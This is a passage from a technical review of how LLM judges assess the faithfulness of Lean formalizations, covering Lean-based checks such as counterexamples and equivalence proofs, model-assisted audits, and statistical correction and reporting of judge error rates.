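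These verdict scores combine all 28 categories, so they don't show whether a wrong order of operations is harder to catch than a missing premise. Since every injected error has a type label, the same runs could provide a separate m for each category. Ammanamanchi and colleagues scored models by type of error, but their F1 scores combine missed errors with false alarms. The evidence that judges accept errors involving scope, contradictory hypotheses, default values and library notions consists mainly of examples like the ones above. The only count is that at least six of one judge's 27 false acceptances were structural errors.

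## Settling a disagreement between judge and expert

When a judge and an expert give different verdicts on a formalization, either may be wrong, and asking a third party often just adds another opinion. Checks in Lean can settle some of these disagreements and show the source of others. The most efficient order is to set the criterion, test the formal statement on its own, compare it with one that people already trust, and then return to human readers.

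Lean's results concern formal statements only, so a reader always has to connect them with the text.

| Result in Lean | What it proves | What a reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | The formal statement is false | Whether the text is true in that case |
| A contradiction among the hypotheses | The formal statement is vacuous | Whether the text's own hypotheses are consistent |
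| Proofs of two different answers | The formal statement doesn't single out an answer | Whether the text has exactly one answer |
| Equivalence with a trusted formalization | The two formal statements are true in the same cases | Whether the trusted one matches the text |

If a search finds none of these, it has proved nothing, because a longer search might have succeeded.

### Fixing the criterion

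Lean cannot settle some disagreements. For instance, the reviewers of the injective homomorphism disagreed about whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated, and only a rule can settle that question.

The criterion also has to cover source texts that are wrong. Nine of the 18 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues list as defective are false as printed. According to one of them, two continuous maps from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X and X is Hausdorff, but the theorem needs Y to be Hausdorff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reproduced the error. GPT-5.2 gave Astra's version a 4, because the result needs the condition on Y, but gave Opus's essentially identical version a 10. The objection is mathematically correct, but it applies to the textbook. Both versions pass if the rule is to translate the text as written, but fail if it is to state the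 theorem the author meant.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, chose the second rule. They formalized the main theorems of 50 research papers by hand and corrected a statement when the paper had a gap. When they couldn't tell what a paper's authors meant, they asked them.

### Counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses

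Che and colleagues ran three kinds of automatic test on their 1,527 labelled formalizations. The first searches for a counterexample to the statement as written. The second replaces the conclusion with `False`, so a proof of the modified statement shows that the hypotheses are contradictory. The third drops one hypothesis at a time and checks whether the theorem still holds. All three work on the statement the kernel receives, after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in what the code leaves implicit. A test typically takes about a third of a second.

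The first two tests flagged 47 formalizations, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful, a precision of 96%. Random testing found counterexamples to 41 of the 47, and the kernel confirmed each one. The other six had contradictory hypotheses.

The published scores imply that about 920 of the 1,527 formalizations were unfaithful, so the two tests found only 5% of the errors. Most of the other unfaithful formalizations are true and consistent but differ in meaning from the text. They may have a quantifier in the wrong place or cover the wrong domain, and nobody can see that without reading the text. Random testing also works only on statements that Lean can evaluate on concrete values, which rules out most theorems about topological spaces, for example. Only one of the 47 errors found was among the 149 graduate-level formalizations.

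Dropping hypotheses flagged 38 more formalizations, 30 of which (79%) were labeled unfaithful. About 60% of the whole collection was labeled unfaithful, so an unnecessary hypothesis is at most weak evidence of unfaithfulness. When Lean can prove a theorem without one of its hypotheses, the versions with and without that hypothesis are equivalent, so including it is an error only if a formalization must restate the original text.

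Suppose a function moves an integer `x` into the interval from `lo` to `hi` by computing `max(lo, min(hi, x))`. The claim that the result is at most `hi` needs the hypothesis `lo ≤ hi`, since `lo = 1`, `hi = 0` and `x = 1` give 1, which is greater than `hi`. The claim that the result is at least `lo` doesn't need the hypothesis, and if the text of that claim doesn't mention it, a strict reviewer would reject a formalization that includes it.

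The judge, Qwen3.5-122B, had rejected 40 of the 47 formalizations that had a counterexample or a contradiction and accepted the other seven. For five of those seven, the expert label agreed with the kernel. The remaining two were the only apparent false alarms, but their expert labels were wrong. Both formalize an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook, which says that n divides (n − 1)! whenever n is not prime, except when n = 4. They let n be any natural number, including 0, which makes the formalized statement false because Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, and 0 doesn't divide 0! = 1. The reference formalization in ProofNetVerif excludes n = 0.

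The kernel was therefore right about all 47 statements, and the judge accepted 15% of them (95% interval 7 to 28%). The judge's false acceptance rate on the whole collection was 13%, so it seems to have been no better at rejecting provably false or vacuous statements than at rejecting other misformalizations.

Che and colleagues also tried adding the kernel's findings to the judge's prompt, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 84.0% compared with 84.5% without them. Letting the kernel overrule the judge would have corrected all seven mistaken acceptances. When there is a proof, it should therefore decide the verdict.

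If the judge rejected the formalization, its stated reason is also worth testing. Among GPT-5.2's rejections of translations by the two newest models, Zhang and colleagues identified nine whose reasons seemed mathematically wrong. Lean refuted four of those reasons. Three others depended on whether a definition matched the textbook's, which Lean can't decide, and testing the last two would have needed a theorem that Mathlib lacks. Even when the reason is refuted, the formalization may still have another fault.

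### Two provable answers to one question

Many competition problems have exactly one answer, which makes a different test possible. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, try several values in place of the answer in the formal statement of such a problem. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the formal statement can't be faithful.

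One problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formalization kept only the condition that the answer divides 12, so Lean accepts the wrong answer 6 as well as the correct answer 3. Substituting a wrong answer would also expose the miniF2F problem about a maximum of 112, since its Lean version is still true with 113 in place of 112.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tested formalizations from three open-weight translation models. Lean accepted at least one value for 46% of the statements and at least two for 5.4%. The test cannot catch an unfaithful statement that allows only one answer, and it depends on a prover finding both proofs.

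Over all their runs with these models, Lin and colleagues collected 225 flagged statements and showed them to two judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both judges called 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful, and they did not agree on the other 21. Since the two proofs establish that all 225 are unfaithful, these counts give a false acceptance rate without any human labels. Requiring both judges to accept would have passed 8% of the statements, and requiring only one would have passed up to 17%. These rates apply only to errors that leave more than one answer provable.

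Lin and colleagues then told both judges that two values pass Lean and asked why. Both changed all 17 verdicts to "unfaithful". The reversals are only limited evidence that the judges found the error, because the question implies that something is wrong with the statement and a judge might simply go along with the suggestion. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the same question about faithful statements, with a false claim that two values pass, and counting the reversals. The case against the 17 statements rests on the Lean proofs, so it doesn't depend on whether the judges changed their verdicts.

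### Equivalence with a trusted formalization

If a trusted formalization of the same text exists, Lean can try to prove it equivalent to the disputed one. BEq first runs a Lean command that looks for a one-step proof in each direction, and then has a language model write proofs. BEq+ uses a fixed set of Lean's proof commands instead of a language model.

Both often fail on equivalent statements. In the latest version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison of expert-confirmed formalizations with other accepted ones, BEq certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent. The one-step command proved 105 of these, and up to eight attempts by a language model added the other eight. If about 96% of the judges' acceptances are correct here, as in the human audits, about eight of the 183 pairs contain an unfaithful formalization. Most of the remaining 70 pairs are then probably equivalent statements for which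 the search found no proof.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, make the proofs easier by preparing them in advance. For each of 178 advanced problems, they have a trusted formal statement T and a hidden set of smaller statements S₁, …, Sₙ, which they call shadows. Each shadow follows from T, and together the shadows imply T. If T says that A implies both B₁ and B₂, for instance, the shadows can be "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". A generated statement G passes if it compiles with its proof and Lean can verify

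G → Sᵢ for every i, and S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ → G.

Passing both checks proves that G is equivalent to T, which is also what BEq+ tries to prove, but here each proof is smaller and Han and colleagues prepared it beforehand. A language model drafted the shadows and proofs, and Lean confirmed that the set was complete. The first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and experts guided the revision of the rest.

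Two mathematicians judged the compiling outputs of six agent set-ups and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Han and colleagues also tested the methods on ProofNet exercises formalized by Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the shadow checks with BEq+ and with a majority of nine votes, three each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The published rates imply these counts:

| Method | m, ShadowBench | f, ShadowBench | m, ProofNet | f, ProofNet |
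|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow checks | 0 of 199 | 3 of 43 (7%) | 0 of 18 | 0 of 72 |
| BEq+ | 12 of 199 (6%) | 35 of 43 (81%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 25 of 72 (35%) |
| Nine votes from three judges | 13 of 199 (7%) | 39 of 43 (91%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

On the ShadowBench outputs, the shadow checks agreed with the experts 98.8% of the time, BEq+ 80.6% and the panel of judges 78.5%. Rejecting every output would have given 82% agreement, more than BEq+ or the judges achieved. The judges rejected nearly all the faithful outputs on ShadowBench, but the same panel accepted more than half of the unfaithful ones on ProofNet.

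On ProofNet, 25 of the 37 outputs that BEq+ failed to certify (68%) were faithful, compared with 80% of all 90 outputs, so a failed search was only weak evidence that an output was unfaithful. The three shadow-check failures came from mismatched names in the Lean code that the automatic repair couldn't fix, not from the mathematics.

A successful equivalence proof isn't always conclusive either, since BEq+ accepted 18 unfaithful outputs. Han and colleagues attribute its errors on ShadowBench to the fact that it compares only the final theorems, while a complete formalization there also needs auxiliary declarations. The ProofNet references have no such declarations, so the six errors there need another explanation. The exercises may have been easy enough for BEq+ to prove both statements separately. Shadow checks could have the same weakness when a shadow follows from facts already in the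 library, but the experts found no unfaithful outputs among those that passed.

The two directions also help to locate the disagreement. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, produced 110 compiling outputs, of which 20 passed both checks, 5 passed only the check that G implies the shadows, 20 passed only the check that the shadows imply G, and 65 passed neither. The five are at least as strong as the intended theorem, so anyone who accepts stronger statements should accept them. For the 20 that passed only the second check, there is a Lean proof that G follows from the intended theorem but no proof of the converse, so G may have an extra hypothesis or lack part of the conclusion. Proving that something is missing still requires a case in which G holds and the intended theorem fails.

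All of this depends on the trusted statement being correct. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after an error turned up in its reference, and they excluded the 31% of ProofNet exercises whose references were known to be faulty. Zhang and colleagues compared nine rejected translations with human-accepted ones. Lean proved four equivalent, and their checker could not process one. In three of the other four, the difference came from the accepted version. One accepted version generalized the exercise to every commutative ring, another used Lebesgue integrals where the text has Riemann integrals, and the third literally translated a false statement that the rejected version had repaired.

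Language-model agents wrote these equivalence proofs, but nobody has to trust the agents. A fixed program inserts both statements word for word, so the agents can't alter them. It also requires each direction of the proof to use its hypothesis and rejects proofs that rely on additional axioms.

### Returning to human readers

Someone has to reread the remaining cases, which are mostly true, consistent statements with no trusted counterpart. Asking reviewers a specific question is more useful than asking them for another grade. For the disputed exercise on matrix groups, reviewers who have the counterexample need to decide only whether the set containing only the zero matrix counts as a matrix group in the textbook.

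Models can help find such questions. In Zhang and colleagues' two-stage review, Claude Opus 5.5 classified each rejection and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. Neither model had access to the human labels. If only one model found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision.

The two-stage review's final classification matched the reviewers' majority on 55 of the 69 human-labelled rejections, but calling every rejection a translation error would have matched on 57. Cohen's kappa, a more informative measure, is 0.41 between the review and the majority, higher than for any pair of human reviewers. When two reviewers agreed, the review gave the same verdict 84 to 91% of the time, slightly more often than the third reviewer did. The review therefore predicts these labels about as well as another person would, although that is a low standard on such difficult cases.

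The second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, largely determined the outcome. It found 46 of the 57 errors working alone, and the two stages together found 47. The first stage had found seven of the ten errors that the final classification missed, but GPT-6.1 Sol overruled it. Sending a case to a human whenever either model reported an error would have caught 54 of the 57 errors, but a human would also have had to review seven of the 12 formalizations that the majority considered faithful.

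Those extra cases can be worth reading. The final classification reported errors in four formalizations that the majority had accepted, and Lean confirmed the errors in two of them, the one without a ≤ b and the one with the impossible isomorphism. Correcting the two confirmed labels would raise the review's agreement from 55 to 57 of 69, and correcting all four would raise it to 59.

That gain is partly an artefact of which cases someone checks. If people reopen a label only when a model disagrees with it, every correction raises the measured agreement. They never make the corrections that would lower it, where model and expert made the same mistake. One example is the formalization about series that both judges and two of the three reviewers wrongly accepted. The third reviewer had failed it, so reopening every case with a dissenting reviewer would have included it. Zhang and colleagues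 cite a follow-up preprint for that correction, *Understanding disagreements in Lean formalization evaluation*, which they describe as a study of how models' judgments can locate and explain disagreements among judges, benchmark labels and human reviewers. Rechecking a random sample of undisputed cases would give an estimate of how many errors nobody noticed. Zhao and colleagues went further and rechecked all 300 of their labels.

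The audit by Browning and colleagues shows that models can also find mistakes in very careful human work. Mathematicians with experience in Lean had written the 50 statements over ten months and checked each one in depth for wrong edge cases and missing hypotheses. The team then ran Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again on every file. They gave the models the paper and the Lean file, and encouraged them to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof that would reveal a mistake. People reviewed everything the models reported.

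| Outcome of the audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant issue | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the paper itself | 7 |
| A mistake in the formalization | 11 |

Twenty-two percent of the reviewed formalizations still contained a mistake (95% interval 13 to 35%). Most of the gaps in the papers are trivial. For example, one theorem holds only if a set is nonempty, and another is false for polynomials of degree 2. But a formalization that copied such a gap would be false, and an expert could easily have approved it as an accurate translation. Misformalizations are also common in other hand-checked collections. The Formal Conjectures repository had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations by 2 October 2026.

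The audit doesn't provide error rates for the models as judges, because the published counts omit both the suggestions that people dismissed and the mistakes that every run missed. Outside teams have since provided some independent evidence about the missed mistakes by submitting proofs, accepted by Lean, of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 can't be false, though they could still be vacuous or differ in meaning from the paper. Browning and colleagues report no further misformalizations since they released the statements.

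## Correcting and reporting results from a judge with known error rates

Most formalizations never get a Lean check of their meaning or a second human reading, so the judge's verdict stands. The harm from its errors depends on what people use the verdicts for.

### What each error costs

Someone who filters training data for a prover needs to know how much of the accepted data is unfaithful. That share is

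em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

When Qwen3.6-27B judged the ProofNetVerif sample, where 68% of the formalizations were unfaithful (e = 68%), 24% of those it accepted were unfaithful. If a better translator lowered e to 10%, the same judge error rates would give only 1.7%. *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* therefore treats the precision of acceptances as the main figure for a filter, and treats m, the share of unfaithful formalizations that the judge accepts, as a warning of what happens if the translator gets worse or the mathematics gets harder. False rejections matter less here, because the translator can usually write more formalizations.

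The damage also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a false statement wastes computing time because the prover can never prove it. If the prover learns from finished proofs, false statements drop out automatically, but weakened and vacuous ones remain. In training based on proof search, even a false statement can be useful. For example, x² ≥ x fails for some real numbers, but a prover that splits the problem at x = 1 can still learn from a proof of the case x ≥ 1. Neither effect helps when training a translator, because each unfaithful pair is an example of a wrong translation.

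For a gate in front of a shared library, m matters most because, as in Fyan, later work builds on accepted statements without checking them again. If 1,000 statements arrive with e = 3% and m = 30%, about nine wrong ones get in. A false rejection takes some reviewing time, or risks an unfaithful replacement if a model revises the statement. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a system revised its formalizations until they passed several automatic checks, and annotators labelled 25 problems from each dataset. On a set of everyday-English inferences, the checks rejected six correct first drafts, two of which ended up incorrect. On ProofNet, they rejected four correct first drafts, none of which ended up incorrect. The system never revises a draft that passes, so a correct draft can become incorrect only after a false rejection.

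Measuring a translation system's accuracy requires both the judge's false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate. False acceptances raise the score, false rejections lower it, and the two effects rarely cancel exactly.

### From the acceptance rate to the faithful share

Let s be the share of compiling outputs that are faithful, so s = 1 − e, and let p now stand for the share that the judge accepts. The accepted outputs are the faithful ones it doesn't reject and the unfaithful ones it misses:

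p = (1 − f)s + m(1 − s) = m + (1 − f − m)s.

Solving for s gives

s = (p − m) / (1 − f − m).

If the judge accepts 60% of the outputs and m = f = 10%, then s = 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%. Out of 100 outputs, the judge would then accept 56.25 of the 62.5 faithful ones and 3.75 of the 37.5 unfaithful ones, which adds up to the observed 60. The share of all source statements that the system translated faithfully is s times the share of its outputs that compiled.

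Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The result is only as good as the two error rates. The two-judge rule accepted 2 of Aristotle's 6 unfaithful compiling outputs, which gives m a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 70%. Here is what that range does to the estimate when p = 60% and f = 10%:

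| m | Corrected faithful share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 33% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | impossible (−50%) |

The last row is impossible because a judge with m = 70% and f = 10% accepts at least 70% of any set. So an audit with six unfaithful outputs is compatible with a true faithfulness rate anywhere from 0 to about 63%, even if f and p are known exactly.

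Whether m or f matters more depends on the system under test. A small error in the estimate of m is multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − f − m) in the corrected share, and a small error in f by s/(1 − f − m). In the example these factors are 0.47 and 0.78. For a system with s = 95% they are 0.06 and 1.19, so the accuracy of the corrected share depends almost entirely on f. GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling outputs. Correcting this figure with the judge's estimated error rates on the older agent gives about 95%, but using f = 12% gives slightly above 100%.

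### Intervals

An interval for s has to include the uncertainty in p, m and f. Suppose that the judge grades n outputs, and that m and f come from u unfaithful and v faithful labelled outputs. The squared standard error of s is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² m(1 − m)/u + s² f(1 − f)/v] / (1 − f − m)².

Lee and colleagues build their 95% interval on this formula. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group, make a similar adjustment to p, shift the centre slightly, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. The additions keep a small sample with no errors from implying that the judge is perfect.

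For p = 60%, m = f = 10%, n = 1,000 and u = v = 100, the interval for s is 56% to 70%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 57% to 63%. With the counts from the Aristotle audit instead (2 of 6 for m and 3 of 47 for f), the interval for s is 0 to 66%. Grading more outputs would hardly narrow it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating m from only six unfaithful outputs.

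In simulations with m = 30%, f = 10% and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, whatever that share was. Intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The corrected intervals were again reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

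Their figure of about 200 labels for an interval narrower than 10 points comes from an example where p and m are both 30%. The corrected share is then 0 and the lower half of the interval is cut off, so the figure does not apply in general.

### When the rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that m and f are the same for the new system as for the labelled outputs, but it allows the share of unfaithful formalizations to differ. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two sets. For formalizations, the kinds of error and the choice of Lean encoding could also make it fail.

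The final evaluation judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* accepted an estimated 72.1% of unfaithful drafts on ProofNet and 2.1% on miniF2F (m), and rejected fewer than 3% of faithful drafts on both (f). If it accepted 80% of a new system's outputs, the corrected estimate of the share that are faithful would be 82% with the miniF2F rates and 32% with the ProofNet rates. The estimates of m come from only 13 unfaithful drafts on ProofNet and 7 on miniF2F, so the real difference may be smaller. The judge's agreement with the annotators on ProofNet was still 88.7%, but by the published rates, accepting every draft would have given about 88%.

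A judge's error rates can also differ between two systems on one benchmark. Human audits put the faithful share of the GPT-5.2 agent's compiling outputs at about 70%. If Zhang and colleagues had corrected the agent's 66% acceptance rate with the error rates measured on Aristotle, they would have got 54%. The gap could be due to chance, because Aristotle produced so few unfaithful outputs.

Comparisons between systems need particular care. If one pair of rates is used for both A and B, the corrected difference is

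s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) / (1 − f − m).

When two systems' scores are corrected with the same error rates, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference and is larger, for any judge better than chance. Correcting with shared rates therefore cannot fix a wrong ranking, and it widens the apparent gap between the wrongly ranked systems.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this on multiple-choice biology questions, where an answer key gives the true accuracies. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting with the same error rates for both models increased the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with 1 − f − m at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When each model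 had its own error rates, the interval included the true difference but ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − f − m separately for each system and checking whether the difference is compatible with zero. Passing this check isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in 1 − f − m included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

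### Planning an audit

The safest way to avoid borrowed error rates is to label some outputs of the system under test. Reviewers should see both acceptances and rejections, because m can't be calculated from acceptances alone. Suppose that a share a of the audited acceptances turns out unfaithful and a share b of the audited rejections turns out faithful. If both samples are random, then

s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

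This estimate doesn't divide by 1 − f − m, so it stays stable even when the judge is poor. The same counts give the error rates:

m = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)] and f = (1 − p)b / [(1 − p)b + p(1 − a)].

The weights p and 1 − p are essential. If reviewers read 100 acceptances and 100 rejections from a system with p = 90% and pool the labels without weighting, m comes out too low, because rejections make up half of the audit but only a tenth of the output.

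Suppose again that the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 outputs, that m = f = 10%, and that there is time for 200 labels. The approximate 95% margins for s are:

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| Random outputs, ignoring the judge | ±7 points |
| 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful outputs, to estimate f and m for the correction | ±7 points |
| 100 acceptances and 100 rejections from the system itself | ±5 points |

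If all the labels have to be new, the correction is no better here than ignoring the judge. Its advantage is that the labels can come from an earlier audit. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats having people label a random sample of the same size, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. With m = f = 10%, it does so only if s is between about 17% and 83%. With equal error rates above about 15%, it never does. For a very good translator, it is better to have people read a random sample.

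PPI++, the method that did best in Fiedler's tests, also uses labels from the system under test. It takes the share of labelled outputs that are faithful and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on all outputs and on the labelled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

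An audit also needs enough unfaithful outputs. Two false acceptances among 20 unfaithful outputs give an interval for m of 3% to 30%, and 10 among 100 give 6% to 17%. At Aristotle's unfaithful share of 11%, reviewers would have to read almost 900 random outputs to find 100 unfaithful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of 10 outputs of each kind, then aiming for a ratio of unfaithful to faithful labels of about (1/p − 1)√(m/f). For p = 60% and equal error rates, that means 80 unfaithful and 120 faithful outputs out of 200. Reviewers can't know which outputs are unfaithful before reading them, so they have to sample by something already visible, such as the judge's verdict or disagreement between judges. They then need to weight the results to correct for that selection, because taking unfaithful outputs mainly from the judge's rejections would otherwise bias the estimate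 of m toward zero.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* provides a useful model for sampling and blinding in annotation. It oversampled problems on which two judges disagreed and reweighted the error rates. Annotators saw the outputs in random order, without verdicts or any sign of which method had produced them. For Lean, they saw only the theorem statement and a reference formalization to help them understand the problem. Mixing acceptances and rejections in one batch also avoids the weak blinding in the audit of the agent's rejections.

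The judge's model version, prompt, passing grade and number of votes should be final before anyone compares the judge with the labels. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* finalized its evaluation judge's prompt after measuring the judge's agreement with the annotators. The paper acknowledges that the agreement rates are therefore in-sample, so the judge may do worse on new outputs.

Small audits make this problem worse. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on six unfaithful outputs, and each prompt has a true m of one third. If the prompts erred independently, there would be a 60% chance that at least one caught all six and appeared to have an m of 0. Real prompts make similar mistakes, so the chance is lower. In either case, tuning the prompt on one set of labels and measuring m and f on another avoids the problem.

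The correction treats the expert labels as the truth. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, s estimates the share of statements they would call faithful, which may differ from the share that are faithful. Keeping each reviewer's labels lets researchers recalculate s for each reviewer and see how much it depends on who labeled the statements.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a seven-item checklist for evaluations with language-model judges. Adapted to formalizations and combined with the points above, it asks a report to state:

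- the criterion of faithfulness, and whether the percentages refer to compiling outputs or to all source statements
- the judge's model version, prompt, passing grade and voting rule, how it handles unreadable verdicts, and whether all of this was final before the comparison with the labels
- the raw acceptance count next to any corrected share, and the method of correction
- the four counts of judge verdicts against expert labels, with the sampling weights, and m, f and 1 − f − m with their intervals
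- which system produced the labelled outputs, how many people read each one, what they could see, and how often they agreed
- for a comparison, the error rates for each system separately, or the evidence that shared rates are justified
- an interval for the final figure, and whether it covers the choice of outputs, the labels and repeated runs of the judge.

If 1 − f − m is small or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
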